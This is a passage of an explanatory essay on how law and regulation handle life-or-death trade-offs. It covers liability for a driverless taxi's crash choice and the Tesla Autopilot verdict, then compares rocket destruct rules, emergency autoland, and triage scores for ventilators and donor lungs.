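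The software's choice matters in that second claim. The insurer would have to prove negligence, or a defect under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows the EU's old directive and lacks the new one's presumptions. But both sides are companies that can afford engineers, and the family doesn't have to wait for the dispute to end.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 determines which cars may drive themselves. Ministers must write a Statement of Safety Principles that aims for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent" human drivers. The government asked for evidence on the statement in June 2025 and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

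"Careful and competent" could support either side in this crash. A careful driver would probably brake hard rather than steer into a cyclist, which suggests that the taxi fell short. But the fleet could still be much safer than careful drivers. The statement could resolve this by specifying whether a car may ever move a serious danger onto a bystander.

The Act also protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself. A company that takes responsibility for the car's driving commits an offence if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds what it should have disclosed, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. A maker with a policy for choosing between victims would therefore take a serious risk by hiding it.

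### American juries and the Tesla verdict

American states generally have nothing like the German keeper's strict liability, and Diestel considers victims much worse off in such systems. The family could sue the operator for negligence or the maker for a design defect, which states test for in different ways. Under the consumer-expectations test, jurors ask whether the car was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Many would probably say they don't expect a car to steer at a cyclist. Under the risk-utility test, jurors ask whether the design's risks outweighed its benefits. The family usually has to identify a reasonable alternative, and braking in lane is an obvious one. The maker would reply that braking would have killed three people, so the jury would have to judge the trade-off.

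Another approach is to treat the car like a negligent driver. In 2018 a motorcyclist sued General Motors on this basis after a collision with one of its Cruise cars. The company settled, so the case produced no ruling. This approach could appeal to a family because they could argue about what the car did on the road instead of hiring experts to criticise its code.

The best-known recent verdict, *Benavides v. Tesla*, concerned driver assistance and involved no dilemma. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died, and he was severely injured.

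In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash. The jury awarded $19.5 million to the estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) covered the company's first attempt to overturn the verdict, which Judge Beth Bloom rejected in February 2026.

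Tesla has since appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. Several outside parties filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company shouldn't be punished when the jury mainly blamed the driver. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a brief in which the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia ask the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, which would be about $128 million on the figures above.

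The Chamber makes the objection most relevant to crash policy, that the verdict would impose a duty to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. The plaintiffs had faulted Tesla largely for what it left out, arguing that it should have kept Autopilot off roads it wasn't designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive.

### Whether paying for harm favours braking

Many lawyers would advise a maker to have the car brake in its lane, because that is easier to defend than a formula that selects a victim. But the size of the likely payments also matters, and it can support either choice.

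Suppose that the taxi operator also writes the software, as Waymo does, so that the same company pays in Germany whatever the car does. Suppose too that each death would lead to €300,000 in damages, and that braking would have killed all three pedestrians. Damages fall if victims contributed to the accident, and these pedestrians stepped into the road without looking. If f is their share of the blame, the company pays:

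braking: 3 × (1 − f) × €300,000

swerving: €300,000

| Pedestrians' share of the blame | Company pays if the car brakes | Company pays if the car swerves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €900,000 | €300,000 |
| two-thirds | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| 80% | €180,000 | €300,000 |

Braking costs the company less than swerving only when the pedestrians bear more than two-thirds of the blame. German law generally doesn't hold children under ten responsible for road accidents, so if the three pedestrians were eight years old, f would be zero and the company would save money by swerving. It might save money by braking if they were careless adults.

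Damages also depend on other personal characteristics. The maintenance part of a German award depends on who relied on the victim and for how long, so the death of a young parent usually leads to a larger claim than the death of a pensioner. A survivor who needs lifelong care can have a larger claim than either. A company that trained its software to minimise insurance claims would therefore teach it to weight people by age and family circumstances, which the Road Traffic Act forbids when lives are at stake. The company might never notice, because its formula would include only money.

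In the United States, and in product claims generally, the incentive to brake is stronger. If the car swerves, the victim is often blameless, and the family can argue that braking was the safer design. If the car brakes in a straight line, it hits people who were already in its path, and the maker can say that the car did what driving instructors teach. Suppose that courts hold the maker liable for 10 per cent of deaths after braking and 60 per cent after swerving, with the same damages for each person. On average, the maker then pays damages for 0.3 deaths when the car brakes and 0.6 when it swerves, although braking kills three times as many people. These percentages are invented, but swerving is more expensive for the maker whenever it is more than three times as likely to lead to liability.

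### The Pinto memo and the danger of writing things down

A written trade-off may also make a jury angry. The standard example is the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. In the popular version, Ford calculated in a memo that paying for burn deaths would be cheaper than fixing the tank, and a jury saw the memo and punished the company.

The memo existed, but Ford wrote it in 1973 and sent it to NHTSA to oppose a proposed rule on fuel leaks in rollovers. It covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks across the industry and used the regulator's value of $200,000 per life. At $11 per vehicle, complying would have cost about $137 million. Ford put the benefit at $49.5 million, mostly from preventing 180 deaths and 180 serious burns.

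The law professor Gary Schwartz showed in 1991 that the jury in the main Pinto case, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, never saw this memo. The jury did hear about Ford's crash tests and cheap improvements the company had put off. It awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. The appeals court upheld the reduced sum in 1981 and criticised Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits".

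The real case still gives makers some reason to worry, because the court objected to the balancing itself. An experiment published by the economist Kip Viscusi in 2000 supports that worry. Mock jurors tended to set higher punitive damages against a company that had sold a dangerous product if it had weighed the cost of safety against lives. Using a higher value for each life didn't protect the company, and seemed to raise the award by giving jurors a larger number to start from.

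But *Grimshaw* was about lives and money, while the taxi's choice was between lives. Jurors might see a rule meant to save more people quite differently, even if they disagreed with it. A table like the one in the Google patent, which puts a missed turn on the same scale as hitting a pedestrian, would be riskier for a maker. The maker could reduce this risk by leaving comfort and travel time out of the calculation whenever someone might be seriously hurt.

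### Why silence may not protect a maker

Leaving the choice unwritten also has legal risks. A maker of driverless cars can easily foresee that one will some day have to hit somebody. If it hasn't considered what the car will do, a plaintiff can argue that this omission is the defect. Schwartz and Diestel both consider a car without adequate crash software defective, and the *Benavides* jury was willing to punish a company for safeguards it hadn't built. In Germany, the Road Traffic Act requires makers to assess the vehicle's risks and show the authorities how they did it, so they can't avoid paperwork anyway.

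Under the new EU directive, a maker that can't or won't produce the relevant records may face a presumption that its car was defective. With a documented policy, the maker can show the court the alternatives it considered, its test results and its reasons for choosing one response. European courts generally award damages to compensate victims, not to punish companies, so an embarrassing memo increases damages much less than it might in Florida. Even in the United States, concealment can hurt a company more than the crash itself, as it did Cruise after the dragging in San Francisco.

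So liability probably pushes makers towards simple braking rules, though the Pinto memo is a poor explanation of why. The main reason is that a person the car steers into is usually a more sympathetic plaintiff than one who stepped in front of it. A maker that chose braking after studying the alternatives can write down its reasons and defend them in any of these courts. A policy of swerving would be harder to defend, even if it saved more people.

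### When nobody can explain the swerve

Suppose the taxi was driven by a neural network trained on human drivers, and the maker's engineers can't explain why it steered at the cyclist. In Germany and Britain this doesn't affect the family's first claim, because the insurer pays either way, but it matters a great deal to anyone suing the maker.

The new EU directive deals with this most directly. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. The directive's preamble adds that a maker who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. A court can also presume a defect when proving one is excessively difficult, and the preamble gives having to explain an AI system's inner workings as an example. The family would still have to show that a defect was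 likely, and a court might not see a swerve that saved three people as a defect.

Diestel proposes a test that doesn't require explaining how the car's software reached its decision. A court would compare the car's behaviour with that of competing autonomous cars and with what it would require of an average human driver. If an average driver would have braked, and other driverless taxis do too, the maker would have trouble defending the swerve. The test works well for ordinary mistakes, but there may be few comparable cases for a rare dilemma.

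A British insurer would find it harder to recover its money. Under the 1987 Act, the maker has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when the maker supplied the product. A maker might argue that no known test would have revealed this behaviour in its network. The insurer could answer that the maker knew the network was opaque and sold it anyway.

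American plaintiffs can sometimes use the failure itself as evidence of a defect. Florida courts, for example, have long let juries infer a defect when a product malfunctions in normal use. Rabb (2026), in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*, reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded in 2017. This inference may not help against a taxi that avoids three people and hits one, because the taxi may have done what its training rewarded. The family's lawyers might do better to argue that the maker could have used a braking rule and should never have sold a car whose choices it couldn't explain.

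## Rocket destruct systems and emergency autoland

A machine's actions in an emergency are much easier to explain if it was following rules that people wrote beforehand. Two aerospace systems already work this way. One destroys a rocket or shuts down its engines when the rocket strays towards people, and the other lands a small aircraft when the pilot can't.

### How a rocket's destruct system works

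For decades, an officer on the ground watched each American rocket and sent a destruct command if its path became dangerous. Onboard software can now do this instead. A Falcon 9 made the first launch with such a system on 19 February 2017, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX Launch Pioneered Autonomous Termination System*.

The system tracks the rocket with satellite navigation and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Duplicate processors check the data against rules that engineers can set for each flight, according to a presentation from UNOOSA (2019), the UN's space office. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) describes a version in which different rockets share the same core software and engineers load a mission data file for each.

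US federal regulations (eCFR, *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* and the sections after it) require the destruct system to end a flight if valid data show that the rocket has crossed a safety limit that engineers set beforehand. If flying on could take the rocket across a limit, the system must also end the flight when tracking data fail or when the rocket nears conditions that could disable the system. A rocket that loses its position data may therefore continue far out over an empty ocean, but not when it is approaching a coastal city.

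Engineers weigh the moral tradeoffs when they set these limits. Blowing up a rocket above a town could drop debris on the town when a few more seconds of flight would have carried the wreckage out to sea. The regulations therefore require limits that don't trigger an abort if it would raise the total risk to the public. The limits must also stop a rocket from adding to that risk once it can no longer complete a useful mission, and collecting data about the failure doesn't count as useful.

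People are too slow to decide when to destroy a rocket that is off course. Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* estimates that an officer had 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide, and a mistake could destroy a rocket needlessly. UNOOSA's presentation estimates that removing the officer gains three to five seconds. At 2 km/s, four extra seconds let a rocket fly 8 km further before the system has to act, with no added danger to people beyond the safety boundary. Some rockets will recover in that time. Removing the officer also sacrificed little judgement, since the job was mainly to compare the rocket's path with that boundary.

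The rule still depends on working hardware. Aerospace America reports that when SpaceX's Starship failed in April 2023, its software automatically issued a destruct command, but the rocket didn't break up promptly. Wayne Monteith, a former head of commercial space at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told the magazine he couldn't think of a bigger issue for the company.

### A numerical limit on casualties

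The FAA licenses commercial launches, and an operator may launch only if the risk of casualties among the public, meaning deaths or serious injuries, stays within fixed limits.

| Who or what is at risk | Limit per launch |
|---|---|
| The public as a whole | 0.0001 expected casualties (1 in 10,000) |
| Any one member of the public | 1 in 1,000,000 chance of becoming a casualty |
| Staff of neighbouring launch operations, together | 0.0002 expected casualties |
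| Any one of those staff | 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a casualty |
| An aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a hit by dangerous debris |
| A critical asset, such as a military facility | 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its function |

The first figure excludes people in aircraft and the neighbouring staff, who have their own limits. It combines the risks from debris, toxic releases and distant blast effects. Re-entries have a separate limit of the same size.

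For debris, the basic calculation is:

expected casualties = probability of impact × casualty area × population density

The casualty area is the area of ground in which the debris would kill or seriously injure anyone present. Suppose debris with a casualty area of 100 m² (0.0001 km²) has a 0.001 probability of landing in a particular district.

| People per km² | Expected casualties | Within the limit? |
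|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00001 | yes |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | just |
| 2,000 | 0.0002 | no |

In the last case, the operator would have to change the route, make a failure less likely or launch when fewer people are there. A real analysis adds up the risk from many pieces of debris across many places.

The individual limit prevents an operator from meeting the collective one by concentrating the danger on a few people. Suppose the same debris could land only within one hectare (10,000 m²) where a single farmer lives. Expected casualties are 0.00001, a tenth of the collective limit. But the farmer's risk is 1 in 100,000, ten times the individual limit, so the launch can't go ahead. A policy for cars that only minimised total harm would give no such protection to someone who usually cycles alone.

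Operators must also consider how bad a failure would be, even if it is unlikely. If the 0.001 in the example is the chance that the rocket fails, a failure would cause 0.01 expected casualties even in the least crowded district. That is ten times the level above which an operator needs a way to abort the flight or a sufficient record of reliability.

None of these calculations requires anyone's age or sex. The operator has to estimate where people will be at launch and how well buildings or vehicles would shelter them, and the debris model uses a "representative person". A person's role matters, however, since staff at a neighbouring launch operation may face ten times the individual risk of other people. Property has separate limits, so an operator can't offset a danger to people by protecting a satellite.

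### Who chose the number

In 2014, IAASS, an international association for space safety, recommended casualty risk limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. It wanted the risk to be a reasonable fraction of what other transport imposes on bystanders, allowing for public "outrage", and low enough that no casualty would be statistically likely for many years.

The FAA authorised 204 commercial space operations in fiscal 2025, according to Walsh's *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing*. If each had posed the maximum risk allowed to the general public, the expected total would have been about 0.02 casualties, a rate of one every 49 years. The FAA forecasts up to 4,288 operations over the next ten years, which on the same assumption would mean up to 0.43 expected casualties over the decade. The limit applies to each mission, so the total risk allowed grows with the number of missions.

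Some in the industry want a higher limit, and the *Launch and Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee Recommendation Report* (2026) asks the FAA to consider one. The FAA committee, made up of industry and government representatives, argues that the present limits are more than 15 years old and may make inland launches unfeasible. It also objects that the FAA began counting risks to more ships without raising the amount of risk allowed.

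As an alternative, the FAA suggested to the committee an annual risk budget for the whole industry, based on the industry's value to the nation. Committee members didn't agree on any approach. Launch companies gain from a looser limit, while the people under the flight paths bear the risk, so the committee's view shouldn't settle the matter. But with a published limit, anyone can work out the effect of changing it. Doubling it, for instance, would allow the launch over the district with 2,000 people per km².

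### When people are aboard

Blowing up an uncrewed rocket mainly costs money, but blowing up a crewed one could kill the crew. NASA's *Safety Considerations when Repurposing Commercially Available Flight Termination Systems* (2023) points out that crewed rockets still need a termination system to protect the public.

Destruct systems have to be designed differently for crewed rockets. NASA explains that for uncrewed rockets, designers generally treat failing to destroy the rocket as worse than destroying it by mistake, so one serious software error can be enough to end the flight. A single fault must not be able to destroy a crewed rocket. Engineers also have to consider whether to delay the explosion so the crew can escape, and whether people should be able to override the system.

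A delay does not have to put the public in more danger. If the crew capsule needs three seconds to get clear and the rocket is travelling at 2 km/s, engineers can move the safety limit 6 km further from the coast. However, the system will then abort some flights that might have recovered. Astronauts have also accepted the risks of the flight, unlike the passengers in a hijacked airliner, whom the German constitution protects from being shot down.

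A destruct system doesn't work for a capsule returning from orbit. The FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee says an explosion would scatter the debris that threatens people, and thinks vehicles that carry people should not carry explosives. A re-entering vehicle also passes over each town so quickly that an abort meant to protect one could drop wreckage on another. The committee wants such vehicles exempted from the rule on severe accidents. That may be reasonable, but it makes the choice of route and the vehicle's reliability more important, because there may be no good emergency action.

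### Landing when the pilot can't

Garmin's Autoland is for emergencies in which the pilot is incapacitated. It came into service in 2020, and more than 2,500 aircraft now have it (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). Anyone on board can start it by pressing a button, and it can also activate itself. It then analyses flight data to find a safe place to land, alerts air traffic control and lands the aircraft.

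Distance, weather, fuel and runway length all affect the danger, so the nearest airport isn't always the best. The choice can also shift risk from one person on board to another. Suppose a pilot has had a stroke and two passengers are well. A short runway ten minutes away carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash that kills everyone, and a long one 30 minutes away carries a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the longer flight makes the pilot 5 percentage points more likely to die, the short runway leads to far fewer expected deaths, about 0.003 against 0.05, but exposes each passenger to ten times the risk.

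These numbers are invented, and no system could make this trade-off well from only flight data and the press of a button. A sensible fixed rule would exclude runways below a set safety margin and choose the nearest of the rest. The margin would then determine how much risk the passengers bear for the pilot's sake, whoever they are.

Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen, Colorado, suddenly lost cabin pressure with two pilots and no passengers on board. According to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*, Autoland took control, and the pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave it engaged. It landed the aircraft safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* first reported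 that the pilot was incapacitated, but later linked to an update that described the crew's decision as deliberate.

The first real use of Autoland tested the landing but not quite the emergency Garmin designed it for, because two conscious pilots were there to watch the system. As of October 2026, it was the only recorded real-world activation. One success is weak evidence of reliability, since even a system that fails half the time has a 50% chance of succeeding on its first use. Confidence in Autoland therefore has to come mainly from testing and certification.

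### Why a street is harder

Both systems have provoked far less argument than crash algorithms, even though the launch rules openly permit a certain number of expected deaths and injuries. One reason is that the people at risk are anonymous. A launch operator works with population densities, while a car detects a particular pedestrian and cyclist a second before it hits one of them. Car designers don't know the victims in advance either, so the difference is partly superficial, but a car's sensors make it possible to treat people differently.

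A more important difference is how much people can control the surroundings. A launch operator can clear people from the danger area, fly over the sea or wait for another day. Air traffic controllers can keep other aircraft away from a runway when Autoland announces that it is coming, but a city can't empty its streets for each taxi. A rocket's destruct system can also usually lower the danger to everyone by sacrificing an expensive machine. Braking a car often lowers the danger to everyone too, but swerving may put someone new at risk.

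Rocket launches are also much rarer than car trips, so the launch limit would be far too lax for cars. At 0.0001 expected casualties per trip, a fleet making 10 million trips a year could kill or seriously injure 1,000 people annually. At the rate in Waymo's crash record, the same fleet, driving five miles per trip, would have roughly one crash with a serious injury or death every two years.

A regulator could still set a much stricter limit for cars, with a collective limit for each fleet and an individual limit for people on any street. The individual limit would stop a company from reducing its average by concentrating risk on one neighbourhood. But it wouldn't determine what a car should do after its brakes fail, because every remaining path might exceed the limit. Launch operators rarely need a rule for that situation, because they don't launch a rocket that can't meet the limits.

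## Written scores that ration ventilators and organs

Unlike a launch operator, a hospital that runs out of ventilators can't wait for a safer day. It has to rank patients for treatment, a process called triage, and some of those near the bottom will die. Medicine has written many of these trade-offs into public scores. Some scores go further than any published rule for cars by openly ranking some people ahead of others for reasons that include age. But clinicians and agencies apply the scores, and there is usually time to check a result, request an exception or turn down an offer.

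### Two patients and one ventilator

Many ventilator protocols start from the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment). According to *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*, a European working group developed it in 1994 to describe organ damage in patients with sepsis. Doctors rate each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, using the worst readings from the past 24 hours, for a total of 0 to 24. The group didn't design the score to predict death, but 20 of the 26 Covid-19 ventilator policies in one survey used it.

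An early version of the University of Pittsburgh's model policy, which influenced many American hospitals in 2020, for example, converts a patient's SOFA total into priority points: 1 for a total below 6, 2 for 6 to 8, 3 for 9 to 11 and 4 for 12 or more. It adds 2 points if another illness will probably kill the patient within five years, or 4 if death is likely within one year. The patient with the fewest points has the highest priority. The table applies this to two invented patients, a 68-year-old with a serious heart condition (A) and a 45-year-old who was healthy before the infection (B).

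| | Patient A, 68 | Patient B, 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 4 | 3 |
| Blood clotting | 0 | 1 |
| Liver | 0 | 0 |
| Circulation | 1 | 3 |
| Brain | 0 | 1 |
| Kidneys | 0 | 2 |
| SOFA total | 5 | 10 |
| Priority points for SOFA | 1 | 3 |
| Priority points for other illness | 2 | 0 |
| Final score | 3 | 3 |

Patient A's organs are in much better shape than B's, but the points for A's heart condition make their scores equal. The policy breaks ties in favour of the younger age group, so B gets the ventilator. Without the points for other illness, A would have had much higher priority. Disability groups objected to such points because the points lower a patient's priority even when the other illness barely affects the chance of surviving the infection.

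Under the Pittsburgh policy, a triage team, rather than the patients' own doctors, decides who gets a ventilator, and families can appeal. The team also reassesses patients and may take a ventilator away from someone who is getting worse.

Hospitals seem to have rarely, if ever, used these scores to refuse anyone a ventilator. New York had published a SOFA-based guideline in 2015 but didn't activate it in spring 2020, when its hospitals were under extreme pressure. Arizona, Idaho and a few other states activated crisis standards of care, the rules for times when demand exceeds capacity. Even there, hospitals mostly coped by moving patients, opening extra beds and stretching their staff. There was no national count, and some rationing probably happened informally. Most of the evidence about the scores therefore comes from researchers who applied them to patients' records afterwards.

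### How well SOFA predicted death from Covid-19

Researchers often judge a score like this by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction would give 1.

SOFA scores predict death in Covid-19 patients much better in some studies than in others. Fayed, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction*, studied patients with severe respiratory distress. *Derivation and external validation of predictive models for invasive mechanical ventilation* gives their AUC as 0.883, which is very good. *Predictive Value of SOFA and qSOFA for In-Hospital Mortality in COVID-19 Patients* reports an AUC of 0.80 among 133 patients at one Romanian hospital. But in *Serial SOFA‐score trends in ICU‐admitted COVID‐19 patients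 as predictor of 28‐day mortality*, where every patient needed help with breathing, the first SOFA score had an AUC of only 0.57. The average score over the patient's stay had an AUC of 0.77, but a triage team has to decide before that average is available.

The largest of these studies covered 15,112 patients at 86 American centres. SOFA scores taken before patients were put on a ventilator predicted death poorly, and worse than age alone, according to *Development and Internal Validation of a New Prognostic Model*. This study deserves the most weight because of its size and because a triage team would have had the same information. The result is also medically plausible, because Covid-19 mainly affects the lungs. Patients who need a ventilator therefore tend to have similar lung scores, and their other organs may still be working fairly well. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting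 mortality* also found that age was the better predictor in Covid-19.

Even an accurate forecast of death wouldn't be enough for triage, which also depends on how much a ventilator would improve a patient's chance of survival. SOFA doesn't measure that improvement. A patient whose chance rises from 80 to 90 per cent with a ventilator gains less from it than one whose chance rises from 5 to 50 per cent.

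### The score's errors for Black patients

Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, found that among 95,549 intensive-care patients, Black patients were less likely to die in hospital than White patients with the same SOFA score. SOFA therefore overestimated Black patients' risk, and a protocol based on it would have given them lower priority than their real chances of survival justified. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* cites a study of 166,751 intensive-care patients from before the pandemic, in which SOFA and two similar scores predicted too many deaths among Black and Hispanic patients.

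Studies of Covid-19 patients provide similar but less conclusive evidence. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* analysed 2,320 patients from five hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. Black patients were more likely than White patients to score 6 or more, but Hispanic patients were not. This alone doesn't prove that the score was wrong, since the Black patients may have been sicker when they arrived. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* also found higher scores among Black patients, but no significant difference in deaths. That suggests the scores overstated Black patients' risk of dying, though the study may have been too small to detect a real difference in deaths.

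The kidney part of the score may be one cause. It relies largely on creatinine, a waste product that builds up in people with chronic kidney disease, which is more common among Black Americans. Someone with stable kidney disease and a creatinine level of 2.5 mg/dL gets 2 SOFA points before the infection has done any damage. If the infection adds 4 more, the total is 6 instead of 4, and the patient drops a level under the Pittsburgh policy. Some researchers have proposed modified versions of SOFA to reduce the problem.

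The formula doesn't include race, so nobody could have found this error by reading it. Researchers found it by comparing the scores with thousands of recorded deaths. A regulator checking cars the same way would have far fewer cases.

### Germany's triage law

When Covid-19 arrived, Germany had no law on triage, only guidelines from doctors' professional societies. Nine people with disabilities or serious illnesses brought a case to the Federal Constitutional Court. On 16 December 2021 it ruled that the legislature had failed to protect disabled people in triage, and so had violated the constitutional ban on disadvantaging people because of a disability. The court was concerned that doctors might treat frailty or another illness as a sign of poor prospects, even though these conditions may have little to do with whether a patient survives the infection. It did accept a patient's chance of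 surviving the current illness as a criterion.

In December 2022 Germany's parliament added section 5c to the Infection Protection Act. Doctors allocating scarce intensive care during an epidemic could consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival, not age, disability, frailty, quality of life or long-term life expectancy. Other illnesses mattered only if they greatly reduced that short-term chance. Two experienced intensive-care doctors had to agree. The law would have prohibited the Pittsburgh points for a shorter life expectancy and the tie-break by age.

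The law also forbade doctors to withdraw treatment from one patient in favour of a new one. If a patient on the last ventilator has a 10 per cent chance of survival, a new arrival would have an 80 per cent chance with it, and neither can survive without it, moving the ventilator raises the expected number of survivors from 0.1 to 0.8, but the law prohibited the move. Supporters could say that taking away a ventilator kills someone who was receiving care, much as swerving kills someone who was out of danger. Doctors could answer that the ban favours whoever arrives first, regardless of medical need.

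Several doctors challenged the law, including two emergency and intensive-care physicians from Bremerhaven, according to Ärztekammer Bremen's *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025). The Constitutional Court declared section 5c void in an order dated 23 September 2025, and the formal ruling was published in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025). The vote was 6 to 2, according to the trade outlet experten. Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) reports that the court found section 5c violated health workers' freedom to practise their occupation. The federal parliament may legislate to fight infectious diseases, but the court held that this power doesn't extend to deciding which patients get treatment when a disease has filled the hospitals.

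Germany's federal and state disability commissioners emphasised in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025) that the court didn't rule on whether the criteria themselves were right. They urged the 16 states, which now have the power to write triage rules, to agree on uniform ones immediately. The Deutscher Behindertenrat warned in *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (2025) that protection might otherwise depend on where a patient lives. The 2021 ruling still stands, so the states presumably inherit the duty to protect disabled patients.

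In a state without its own rules, doctors rely on professional guidelines and general criminal law. Heuking's *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025) points out that the annulment affects their risk of prosecution. A doctor with one ventilator and two new patients can generally treat either without breaking the law. Taking a ventilator from someone who still needs it is much riskier legally, because it could count as homicide even if it saves another patient.

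### The American lung score

The United States uses a score to rank patients for donated lungs. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules for allocating organs, introduced it in March 2023. The previous system sorted patients into groups by distance and blood type before ranking them. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) gives an example in which a patient 249 nautical miles from the donor with an identical blood type came before a much sicker patient at 251 miles whose blood type was only compatible.

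The new score has no such boundaries. It adds up points for each candidate who could medically receive the lungs, and the candidate with the highest total gets the first offer. The table combines the original weights with those in force since 7 May 2026, from OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025).

| Component | Maximum points, 2023 | Maximum points, since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
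| Urgency: expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Joined the waiting list before turning 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Blood type that limits possible donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies that rule out donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height that limits possible donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Has donated an organ in the past | 5 | 4.72 |
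| Short distance between hospitals | 10 | 15 |

HRSA's *A Guide to Calculating the Lung Composite Allocation Score*, from the federal health agency that oversees the network, gives the formulas. For patients aged 12 or over, the two largest components are:

urgency points = 23.61 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

survival points = 23.61 × s / 1826

d is the number of days a patient can expect to live during the next year without a transplant, and s is the number they can expect to live during the five years after one. The urgency score rises more steeply as death approaches. A drop in d from 300 days to 200 adds about 2.5 points, while a drop from 100 to zero adds about 14.4. The survival formula is linear, so every extra day adds the same amount.

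### Where the weights came from

Analysts first worked out the weights the old system implied, which the OPTN had never done before. For lungs from adult donors, distance made up 81 per cent of the effective score, medical priority 10 per cent, blood type 5 per cent and the patient's age 4 per cent.

It then ran an exercise in which 196 people compared pairs of factors and said how much more important one was than the other. Of these people, 44 per cent were transplant-hospital professionals, 31 per cent were patients, and 9 per cent worked for the organisations that recover organs (OPTN, 2020). The group as a whole gave high priority to children, survival with and without a transplant, and patients who are hard to match. Efficiency ranked lower, except among people from the recovery organisations.

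The lung committee had analysts simulate ten sets of weights to see who would receive lungs and who would die waiting, rather than simply adopting the average answer. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found that raising the weight for children above 30 per cent would bring children no further benefit. The committee then invited public comments before sending its proposal to the board.

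This process has clear advantages over the Moral Machine. Participants judged general factors instead of choosing which of two groups to kill, and the committee could see the consequences of the participants' preferences before adopting them. But 196 volunteers are a small sample, and many had a professional stake in the outcome. The results reflect the transplant community's values, which may differ from the wider public's.

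ConsultantLive's *Lung Transplant Waitlist Outcomes Improved After 2023 Allocation System Change* reports better outcomes for people on the waiting list, especially the sickest. But despite careful modelling, patients with blood type O received fewer transplants than expected, and the OPTN corrected their points in September 2023.

### A teenager and a 69-year-old

HRSA's guide works through several imaginary candidates and lists their results in a table, rounded to two decimal places. One is a 16-year-old who is 91 cm tall, has blood type O and, because of antibodies, can accept lungs from only about one donor in a million. Without a transplant, this patient can expect to live 347 of the next 365 days. Another is a 69-year-old who once donated an organ and can expect to live 200 of those days.

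| Component | 16-year-old | 69-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.17 | 3.23 |
| Survival after transplant | 21.34 | 16.42 |
| Blood type | 4.72 | 2.11 |
| Antibodies | 4.72 | 0.45 |
| Height | 4.67 | 0.86 |
| Joined the list before 18 | 18.89 | 0 |
| Past organ donor | 0 | 4.72 |
| Distance | 13.14 | 12.89 |
| Total | 67.64 | 40.69 |

The 69-year-old is in far more immediate danger but has 27 fewer points than the teenager. Most of that gap comes from points for being under 18. The teenager also gains almost 11 points for blood type, antibodies and height, but these would rarely hurt the older patient, because so few donors suit the teenager that the two will hardly ever compete for the same lungs.

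Under these formulas, a 17-year-old who is certain to survive the next year without a transplant ranks above an adult with the same points for everything except urgency and age, unless the adult can expect to live less than about 24 days of that year. Being under 18 is worth as much as four extra years of life after the transplant, out of the five that the score counts.

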